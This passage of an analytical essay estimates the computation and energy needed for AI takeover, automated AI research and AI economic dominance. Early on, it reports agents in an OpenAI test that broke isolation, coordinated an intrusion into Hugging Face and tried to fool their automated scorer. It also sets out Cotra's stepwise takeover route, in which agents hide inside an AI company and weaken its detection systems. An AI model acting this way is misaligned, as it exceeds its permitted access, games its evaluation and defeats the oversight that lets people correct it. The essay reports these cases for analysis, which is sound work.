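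These results show that some skilled attacks take very little computation, but the targets were easy. AISI gave the models initial access to the simulated networks, which had no active defenders, and didn't penalize the models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. It expects larger token budgets to improve the results, since the models were still making progress at 100 million tokens.

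In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to some of its systems. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents got in contact anyway. Roughly 700 then joined the attack.

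The records of the agents' work often ran to many millions of tokens each. If the 700 agents averaged 10 million tokens each and their models had 100 billion active parameters, they used about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP in total. The table compares this with AISI's tests, assuming the same model size and today's ideal rate of 10^13 FLOP per joule.

| Task | Tokens | FLOP | Electricity | Time for one brain-equivalent |
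|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of AISI's narrow tasks | 2.5 million | 5 × 10^17 | 0.014 kWh | 8 minutes |
| One attempt at AISI's 32-step attack | 100 million | 2 × 10^19 | 0.6 kWh | 5.6 hours |
| 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack | 7 billion | 1.4 × 10^21 | 39 kWh | 16 days |

The last row could be wrong by a factor of about 100, since both the token count and the model size are guesses. Even at 100 times the estimate, the agents' electricity would have cost only about $400 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

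The incident also bears on the management problem. The agents divided the work among themselves, and Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have. One agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes another agent that handed its work to a successor with more resources when its own computing budget was running low. But the agents also duplicated work and sometimes clashed, and managing 700 agents is much easier than managing 320 million.

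The agents were a long way from decisive power. They were mainly trying to find out how an automated scorer would judge their test, so that they could fool it. They weren't trying to take over Hugging Face or anything else. They depended on computing budgets that OpenAI had set, and the attack slowed sharply as many of their runs ended. By the estimate above, Karnofsky's 10^30 FLOP is about 700 million times the computation they used.

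OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), goes further. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, she writes, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. This is her personal impression, not a measurement, and she has a particular route in mind:

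1. Agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and keep it running.
2. They recruit newer, more capable models and weaken the systems that should detect them.
3. The company hands over more and more of its work, until the agents control its operations and the development of future AI.
4. Governments and armies come to depend on the same AI, which lets the agents seize power.

Cotra thinks the most advanced agents will probably be able to take the first step within six months. She gives no date for the others. On this route the agents would not have to buy or steal much computing power, because the company would keep providing it.

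## How much computation automated AI research needs

Cotra's takeover scenario depends on AI companies handing their research over to AI. A company needs computation to run the AI researchers, which think and write code, and to run experiments that test their ideas, often by training a model. At present the experiments almost certainly use far more computation than the AI researchers do.

### Running the researchers

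Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, gives figures on the company's own research. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time that August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

The number of agents doesn't reveal how much computation they used, so the following estimate is only an illustration. Suppose the agents' model has 100 billion active parameters and each agent produces 100 tokens a second without a break. Each agent then uses 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and all of them together use

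30,000 × 2 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s,

as much as 600 brain-equivalents. At today's ideal rate of 10^13 FLOP per joule, this takes 60 kilowatts. In a year the agents would perform 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the computation used to train GPT-4.

The assumed speed of 100 tokens a second may be too high. Anthropic's monitoring system checked just over a billion agent decisions in August, or about one per agent every 80 seconds. At the assumed speed, an agent would write 8,000 tokens between decisions, so the agents probably spend some of their time waiting for programs to finish. But the estimate leaves out the text and code that agents read, and a model ten times larger would use ten times as much computation.

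Another estimate is based on the human brain. If an AI company needs 1,000 researchers and matching each one's brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, replacing them all takes 10^18 FLOP/s, which requires 100 kilowatts of power. At 10^17 FLOP/s per brain, the power required is 10 megawatts, or one per cent of a gigawatt data centre's.

### What the agents can do so far

Thirty thousand agents are not equivalent to 30,000 researchers. Anthropic rates its research on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. By August, Claude was "leading" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading, or AL4, means the AI can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports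 that the company acknowledges there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI to rate AI-generated work is risky.

That month, OpenAI similarly announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work. OpenAI aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

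Agents do best when a program can score their results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. They closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or a little over $22 an hour.

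AI agents do much worse on open-ended questions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days to write a paper, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The original papers' authors reviewed the agent-written papers as if for the conference and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

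The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues have made some of the material public so that other experts can judge it.

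Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so lack of computation doesn't explain these failures. The agents needed better judgement, and it is unclear how much computation that would take.

AI can speed up research even if it can't do a whole project alone. The best outside evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considers that share very uncertain. If that share is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to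 about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

METR's figure is higher than those Anthropic had given in public, partly because it includes models that the company has not released. Six weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more but did not claim a doubling, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

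Outsiders can't fully check the result, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Infobae also reports METR's warnings that the benchmarks cover easily verified tasks and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Staff still use the models mainly as assistants. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

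### Running the experiments

Most of an AI company's research computing goes to experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research computing for the final training runs of its models and the rest for experiments, including training runs whose results did not go directly into a product.

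If the same ratio holds for a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the experiments behind it take

9 × 5 × 10^26 = 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

That is about 240 times what the 30,000 agents would use in a year under the assumptions above. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. It did not say what the share was.

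Performing 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP over a year would take about 14 megawatts at today's ideal efficiency. A real site might need ten times as much power. An ideal gigawatt data centre supplies about 3 × 10^29 FLOP a year, enough for 70 research programmes of this size. If doing the research ten times faster took ten times as many experiments, one gigawatt would still be enough in principle.

The energy for automated research at today's pace, or even ten times that pace, is already available. People disagree about whether automated researchers could greatly speed up progress without more chips.

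### Whether fixed hardware would hold software back

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in a 2025 Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that software could improve at an accelerating rate even on a fixed stock of chips. Once AI does the research, better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who find the next improvement sooner. But each improvement is harder to find than the last.

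Which effect is stronger depends on the return to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose software efficiency has just doubled, so the chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

- If r is 2, the next doubling takes 1.4 times as much work as the last one. Twice as many researchers finish it in 0.7 times as long, so progress accelerates.
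- If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much work and the same time.
- If r is 0.5, it takes four times as much work and twice as long, so progress slows.

This calculation assumes that research needs only researchers. If it also needs experiments, extra researchers may end up waiting for chips. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If L is the amount of research labour and E is the computation for experiments, each measured relative to today, a standard formula for research output is

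output = (⅓ × L^ρ + ⅔ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

The one-third weight for labour is based on an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. The table shows what happens if AI increases research labour a thousandfold while the computation for experiments stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Research output compared with today |
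|---|---|
| 2 (labour replaces experiments easily) | 126 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 (labour replaces experiments poorly) | 1.5 times |

In the last row, even infinitely many researchers could not raise output above 1.5 times today's level. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of labour and computation, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computation and comparing their progress. This would be expensive, so they also propose asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

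Experts' guesses differ widely too. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. Its staff had reported a fourfold uplift, so researchers would need to become about 40 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that making them work five times as fast would be enough. If the lower estimate is right, experiments hold research back much less than Anthropic assumed.

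A company short of chips could run smaller experiments and choose them more carefully. This works only if results from small models carry over to large ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scale, at about 2.5 times a year compared with 1.5 times at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme model in which

capability = min(A, T) × T,

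where A is the quality of the algorithms and T, in this formula only, is training compute. If T is 100 and A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. Any further improvement in A is useless until T grows.

But the bias towards large scale may result from the industry's growth. Developers expected to have more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work well on large clusters. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they could look for algorithms that make better use of a fixed supply.

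Cunningham and colleagues also test whether AI progress already sustains itself. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and rises by about 4.5 points for each doubling of effective compute. They estimate r at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. With r at 1, progress keeps its pace only if each doubling of software efficiency also doubles research effort. A doubling corresponds to about 4.5 points, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

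The actual productivity gain per point seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had little or no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is probably too high. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

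This result depends heavily on how fast software improves. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency rises tenfold a year. If research inputs still triple each year, r is then about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, so the 9 per cent estimate would exceed it. With Gundlach's figure of 2.5 times a year, the threshold rises to 18 per cent. Research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold now that companies run so many AI coders, which would raise the threshold further.

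METR found that users of Anthropic's best internal model considered themselves 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. That doubling would exceed the 15 per cent threshold if the newer model scores less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5. But METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Staff gave them with little thought in informal polls, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

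METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. This counts against the idea that research can speed up only as fast as hardware does. The finding doesn't show what would happen on fixed hardware, because Anthropic's training compute was still growing. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computation or data would be major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the study and has little confidence in the conclusion.

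If experiments turn out to be the bottleneck, automated research would still be possible, but it would speed up more slowly, as companies built more chips.

### How much better software could become

Forethought estimates that software could still improve by about 12 orders of magnitude. This is the largest part of its estimate of how far AI can progress using energy captured on Earth, and also the most speculative. The calculation has three steps:

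1. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP. Forethought assumes that GPT-6 will take 10^29, by supposing that training compute grows as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each FLOP were as useful to GPT-6 as to a person, GPT-6 would learn five orders of magnitude less efficiently than a person.
2. The brain is not the best possible learner either. People spend little of their lives on focused study, they can share knowledge only through language, and evolution found the brain's design by blind search. Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that improving on all this could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.
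3. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, and the midpoint is 12.

Forethought's assumption of 10^29 FLOP looks too high for a model from 2026, the year OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Little public data exists on training compute since 2024, so the best check is the earlier trend. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of four to five times a year since 2010. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 10^25 FLOP to train. Three and a half years of growth at that rate gives 1.3 to 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP, about a fiftieth of Forethought's figure. Training runs would reach 10^29 FLOP around 2029.

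The table repeats Forethought's calculation from lower starting points.

| Training compute of the starting model | Gap to a human lifetime | Total room for improvement | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^29 FLOP (Forethought) | 5 orders | 9 to 15 orders | 12 |
| 2 × 10^27 FLOP (trend for 2026) | 3.3 orders | 7.3 to 13.3 orders | 10.3 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.7 orders | 6.7 to 12.7 orders | 9.7 |

With a more realistic figure for 2026, the estimate falls from 12 orders of magnitude to about 10. This correction is smaller than the uncertainty in the second step, which spans six orders of magnitude. The correction also assumes that today's models are as capable as people. If the first AI as capable as people takes 10^29 FLOP to train, the original estimate of 12 holds for that AI.

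The starting point doesn't affect where the improvement would end. If software could learn 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficiently than a person, training a human-level AI would take 10^14 to 10^20 FLOP. An RTX 4090, the gaming card in Byrnes's estimate, could perform 10^20 FLOP in two weeks, 10^17 in 20 minutes and 10^14 in just over a second.

The lowest figure, 10^14 FLOP, is very hard to believe. With today's methods, that much computation would train a model with 4 million parameters on 4 million tokens, the length of a few dozen books. No known method produces anything close to human-level ability from such a small model and so little data. Forethought's estimate doesn't strictly require that this be possible, since some software gains may appear only in larger systems, but the top of its range probably deserves less weight than the bottom.

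Past progress shows that the computation needed for a given level of performance can fall by several orders of magnitude. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computation needed to match GPT-2's performance at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is almost three orders of magnitude. If software efficiency kept tripling every year, a further reduction of ten orders of magnitude would take 21 years.

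Software progress on fixed hardware has to end somewhere, because a machine with a fixed amount of memory can hold only a finite number of different programs, and at least one of them must be the best at any given task. This doesn't help to locate the limit, since the number of programs is enormous. An H100's 80 gigabytes can hold 2^(6.4 × 10^11) different patterns of bits, a number with about 190 billion digits.

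The limit of research ability is probably well above the human level. Humans were the first species on Earth able to do science, and there is no reason to think they are the best possible one. Some people are also far better at research than others, although their brains are built in much the same way.

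## How much computation economic dominance needs

A simple way to estimate T for economic dominance, where AI labour produces at least as much as everyone else together, is to add up the computation of the world's workforce. About 3.5 billion people work, so at 10^15 FLOP/s each they amount to

3.5 × 10^9 × 10^15 = 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP/s.

The table shows how much power machines would use to match that, and repeats the calculation for the ends of Carlsmith's range.

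| FLOP/s per worker | FLOP/s for the workforce | Power at today's efficiency | Power at the CMOS ceiling | Power at the Landauer-based figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3.5 × 10^22 | 3.5 GW | 7.4 MW | 1.2 kW |
| 10^15 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 350 GW | 0.74 GW | 120 kW |
| 10^17 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 35 TW | 74 GW | 12 MW |

The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average. On today's chips, the computation in the middle row would use a tenth of that, and the computation in the bottom row would use ten times as much as the world generates. At the CMOS ceiling, the bottom row's computation would use only about 2 per cent of world generation.

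These figures are calculated as if people worked day and night. A full-time worker puts in perhaps 2,500 of the year's 8,760 hours, while a computer can run for all of them. Machines would need about 10^24 FLOP/s to match only the hours people work, which would take about 100 gigawatts on today's hardware.

### How soon AI chips could match the workforce

Epoch AI counts the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents. One unit is the peak speed of an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or two brain-equivalents. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million units by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were already running. At peak speed, 20 million units perform 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s, or 40 million brain-equivalents, which matches just over 1 per cent of the world's workforce.

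The stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI also finds that quarterly sales of capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the stock's growth will settle near it. On this trend, the stock reached roughly 40 million units by October 2026. The next table extends both growth rates from the end of 2025.

| FLOP/s per worker | H100-equivalents needed | Date if the stock triples every year | Date if it grows 2.5-fold a year |
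|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 17.5 million | already passed | already passed |
| 10^15 | 1.75 billion | early 2030 | late 2030 |
| 10^17 | 175 billion | 2034 | 2035 |

Uncertainty about how much computation the brain performs affects this estimate far more than uncertainty about growth. If 10^13 FLOP/s is enough for one worker, the world has already built enough chips to match everybody.

Most of these chips don't do anything like human work, though. Epoch AI thinks the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Many of the other chips run systems such as those that choose which posts and advertisements people see on social media.

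FLOP/s are also a poor measure of how many AI agents the chips can run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The larger figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

### What a worker earns when computation can do the job

Having as much computing power as the workforce doesn't guarantee producing as much. An economic model by Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, shows what would have to be true for the two to coincide. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic, assumes that AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computation. Replacing one worker takes α FLOP/s, and α differs from one kind of work to another. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is then

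work = L + Q/α,

where L is the number of people doing it and Q is the FLOP/s assigned to it.

Some work is a "bottleneck", meaning that growth can't continue unless the economy gets more of it or pays ever higher prices for it. Restrepo suggests food, energy, infrastructure and science as examples. Other work is "supplementary", meaning that the economy can keep growing without more of it. Hospitality and the arts may be supplementary, and he thinks academic economics might be too.

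Restrepo proves that if computation keeps growing, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside AI. From then on, hiring one more worker has the same effect as adding α FLOP/s. If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

output = A × (Q + H),

where Q is now all the computation in the economy, H is the computation that would replace all the workers, and A is the output from each FLOP/s. When Q equals H, machines and people each produce half. In this model, then, matching the workforce in FLOP/s really is economic dominance. With 100 times as much computation as the workforce, machines would produce 99 per cent of output and workers would earn the remaining 1 per cent.

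Restrepo mentions that the economy's computation might eventually reach 10^54 FLOP/s. That is about 100 million times what the Sun's whole output could power at the Landauer-based figure, but his result doesn't depend on that number. Chips at the CMOS ceiling could supply a hundred times the workforce's computation, or 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP/s, with 74 gigawatts.

A worker's wage in this economy is A × α, the value of the computation the worker saves. An H100 and its electricity cost about 75 cents an hour at Ho and colleagues' prices, and half an H100 supplies one brain-equivalent, or 10^15 FLOP/s. Renting enough computation to replace a worker would therefore cost 38 cents an hour if α is 10^15 FLOP/s and $38 an hour if α is 10^17 FLOP/s.

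Wages might not fall to 38 cents. Restrepo points out that workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so their total wages can't fall below the old level. Firms would instead bid up the price of chips that could do a person's job so cheaply. The argument fails if AI competes with people for something else that is scarce, such as land or energy, though Restrepo expects AI to help increase the supply of both.

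Competition for electricity may already have started. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites an independent market monitor's finding that data centres contributed up to a quarter of a 76 per cent rise in wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern United States. Some observers blame poor forecasts of demand instead.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) also rank tasks by the computation each one needs, but their result is worse for workers. In their model, wages stay high while automation is below a certain threshold, because labour is scarce compared with machines. Past the threshold, an extra machine is as good as an extra worker and wages drop sharply, even though people still do some tasks that machines can't.

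### Work that needs a body

Restrepo's model assumes that computers can do physical work by controlling whatever machinery a job needs, and its Q stands for energy as well as computation. But without such machinery, a data centre can't lift a patient or lay a pipe, however many FLOP/s it has.

Suppose half of all work is desk work and half is physical, and the economy needs both in fixed proportions. If AI takes over all the desk work, the former desk workers can move to physical jobs. This doubles the amount of physical work, so output doubles too. After that, more computation adds nothing. Although AI does half of the work in this economy, nearly all the income goes to people, because computation is plentiful and physical labor is scarce.

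Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption, because firms can redesign jobs and use machinery to save labour. But the example shows why a huge number of AI office workers might not dominate an economy.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) expresses a similar objection in Restrepo's own equations. Moravec's paradox is the observation that seeing and moving, which people find easy, often take a lot of computation, while mathematics and logic take little. If physical bottleneck work needs enough computation, people could keep doing it for a long time and earn a share of the income. They could keep that share forever if machines can never do the work or if the supply of computation stops growing.

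The physical limits of computation are too high to give workers much protection from automation. If 1.75 billion people do physical work and replacing each of them takes 10^17 FLOP/s, the total is 1.75 × 10^26 FLOP/s. Today's chips would need 17.5 terawatts to supply that, but chips at the CMOS efficiency limit would need only 37 gigawatts. A shortage of robots looks like a better reason to expect human physical work to last, since companies had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025.

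Some work may also need a human because customers want one. Restrepo replies that enough computation could make up for the missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. But replacing a human therapist might take so much computation that keeping the human is cheaper. He therefore expects people to keep doing some supplementary work, at wages below the cost of automating it.

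### Customers and owners

AI workers also need customers, and Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of what computation earns now. According to Epoch AI, the company had at least a million H100-equivalents, or two million brain-equivalents, at the end of 2025. By May 2026 its revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion a year, which is at most $22,500 for each brain-equivalent. The true figure is lower, because Anthropic had added chips by May and cloud companies run some of its models on their own hardware. By comparison, the world economy produces about $30,000 per worker a year.

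So Anthropic, a very successful AI company, already earns about as much per H100-equivalent as an average worker produces. Revenue somewhat overstates output, since Anthropic has to buy electricity and other inputs, but the comparison suggests that 10^15 FLOP/s per worker is a sensible unit for the economy as well as the brain. However, 1.75 billion H100-equivalents might not earn at the same rate. Anthropic sells largely to programmers, and the hundredth AI programmer at a firm is probably worth less than the first. Earnings per chip would hold up only if AI became useful in many more kinds of work.

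If AI produced half of the world's output, the income would go to whoever owned the chips. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72 per cent of AI computing capacity delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

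Economic dominance by AI labour could therefore leave particular people and governments in charge. They could tax or share the income. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income or treating computation as a public resource, like land. The danger from the AI itself would come later, if the owners no longer understood or controlled the systems that produced most of their wealth.

### Chips, memory, power and money

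The dates in the earlier table assume that chip production can keep growing at its recent pace. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, projected that computing capacity would grow about 2.25-fold a year, with a factor of 1.35 from better chips and 1.65 from making more of them. It projected 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and Epoch AI's growth rates now imply about 135 million.

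One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all AI chips, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that demand still exceeds supply. Epoch AI found that shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the process that joins memory and processor into one unit) limited production in 2025 more than the supply of processors did. Output is still rising quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice the second quarter's total.

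Power would take longer to arrange than one would expect from the 350-gigawatt figure, because a data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips are rated for, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Matching the workforce with today's chips would therefore take about 700 gigawatts. If new chips become 40 per cent more efficient every year, the requirement falls to about 180 gigawatts by 2030, or somewhat more because older chips would still be running.

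Ostrovsky writes that AI used tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026, and that American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend continues. If the United States still had 72 per cent of the world's AI chips, the world total would be about 140 gigawatts, slightly less than the workforce would need. Our World in Data describes a slower scenario in which all data centres use 3 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030 and AI accounts for about half of that. At present levels of generation, AI's share would average about 50 gigawatts.

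AI companies have had trouble connecting new sites to the grid, so many now generate power on site from natural gas. xAI had a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days this way. Ostrovsky expects power supply to keep up, because electricity is cheap compared with chips, and anyone who can afford the chips can afford the power. Equipment could still run short. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* warns that some of the new technologies going into data centres depend on a few producers, notably in China.

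Money looks like the tightest constraint over the next few years. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projects that the combined investment of five large cloud companies will exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or draw on savings.

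A dollar buys about 30 per cent more computing capacity each year, so for new capacity to grow 2.5-fold a year, spending has to grow about 1.9-fold (2.5 ÷ 1.3). Starting from $1 trillion in 2026, spending would reach about $14 trillion in 2030, roughly an eighth of what the world now produces in a year. Epoch AI argues that growth of this kind is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the whole economy dramatically.

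If spending instead stayed at $1 trillion a year, each year's chip purchases, measured in H100-equivalents, would still be 30 per cent larger than the last. The 2.5-fold growth rate implies about 33 million new H100-equivalents in 2026. From there, the total would reach 1.75 billion in 2036, or about a year later if chips wear out after six years. Freezing spending would therefore delay the crossing by about six years.

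### Factories that build factories

Forethought estimates that chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude in the long run, using energy captured on Earth. It estimates that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity in early 2025, and this share could perhaps grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the economy's total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 300,000-fold increase, which Forethought rounds down to five orders of magnitude.

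AI has already used some of that room for growth. If it now draws 30 gigawatts, its share is close to 1 per cent, and raising that to 10 or 30 per cent would multiply it by only 10 to 30. The total gain would then be 30,000 to 90,000 times, or 4.5 to 5 orders of magnitude.

The 3,000-fold increase in energy is also very ambitious. Increasing electricity alone by that much would give about 10^16 watts, or 6 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Solar panels that convert a fifth of the light they receive would have to catch 30 per cent of that sunlight, about as much as falls on all the land. Economic dominance needs far less energy. If electricity supply grew thirtyfold and AI chips used a tenth of it, they could match 30 human workforces at today's efficiency.

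Restrepo's model assumes that computation grows at some rate, without explaining what determines that rate. Output then grows at the same rate, or faster if AI also does scientific research. He concludes that economic growth need not be explosive, since that would require explosive growth in computation. But an economy that produces more can build more chip factories, so computation might grow faster as output grows.

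The argument for an "industrial explosion" is that AI would first tell human workers what to do, which could make factories much more productive without new machinery. Later, robots would take over the physical work and build more robots, factories and power stations. Each new batch would add to the labour available for making the next one, so production would no longer depend on the number of people.

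The speed of growth depends on how long the machines take to reproduce themselves. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that value had been new buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Factories run by capable AI might double theirs in one year. Growing 100,000-fold takes about 16.6 doublings, which would take about 17 years at one year per doubling and 33 years at two. Growth would be faster if robots became cheaper to make as manufacturers made more of them, as many other products have.

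The two-year figure is probably too short for a whole economy. It leaves out the time needed to build the mines, ports, roads and power lines that factories depend on. Most existing factories also make things other than factory equipment, and converting them takes time. The slowest necessary part would limit the overall speed. For computation, that could well be the chip plants, which need some of the most complicated machines ever built.

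Robots would probably lag behind computation too. Going from 100,000 humanoid robots to 1.75 billion, one for every physical worker in the earlier example, takes 14 doublings. At one doubling a year, that would take 14 years, whereas AI chips could match the workforce in four or five years on present trends. Car makers could shorten the wait by converting existing plants to make robots, and many jobs would need a simpler machine than a humanoid.

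## Capabilities whose cost does run into energy limits

Chips at the CMOS ceiling could match the world's workforce on less than a gigawatt, but some tasks would take more energy than the Sun will ever emit. The energy these tasks need multiplies each time the problem grows by one step, so better hardware hardly helps. If every step doubles the work, a machine a million times more efficient can handle a problem only 20 steps larger.

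### Trying every encryption key

Modern ciphers scramble data with a secret key, usually a random string of 128 or 256 bits. An attacker who knows nothing about the key can try every possible key. An ordinary computer has to overwrite at least one bit to move from one key to the next, so the Landauer limit sets a minimum energy for counting through the keys, even without testing them.

| Key length | Number of keys | Minimum energy to count them at 300 K | Comparison |
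|---|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7 × 10^16 | 0.0002 J | Almost nothing |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^18 J | 270 TWh, over half of what data centres used in 2025 |
| 192 bits | 6 × 10^57 | 1.8 × 10^37 J | The Sun's output for 1,500 years |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10^77 | 3 × 10^56 J | About 3 trillion times the Sun's lifetime output |

Testing a key takes far more energy than counting up to it. On a cryptography mailing list, Adam Goucher roughly estimated that all the sunlight reaching the ground could power 10^30 hashes a second if the hardware ran near the Landauer limit. (A hash is the scrambling operation that bitcoin miners repeat.) If testing a key took as much energy as a hash, trying every 128-bit key would use all that sunlight for 11 years.

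The cryptographer Bruce Schneier made the best-known version of this argument in 1996 and repeated it in *The Doghouse* (2009). He imagined a computer in deep space that gives off its heat at 3.2 kelvin, which lowers the minimum energy about a hundredfold. Such a machine could run a 187-bit counter through all its values on a year of the Sun's output, and a 219-bit counter on the energy of a typical supernova.

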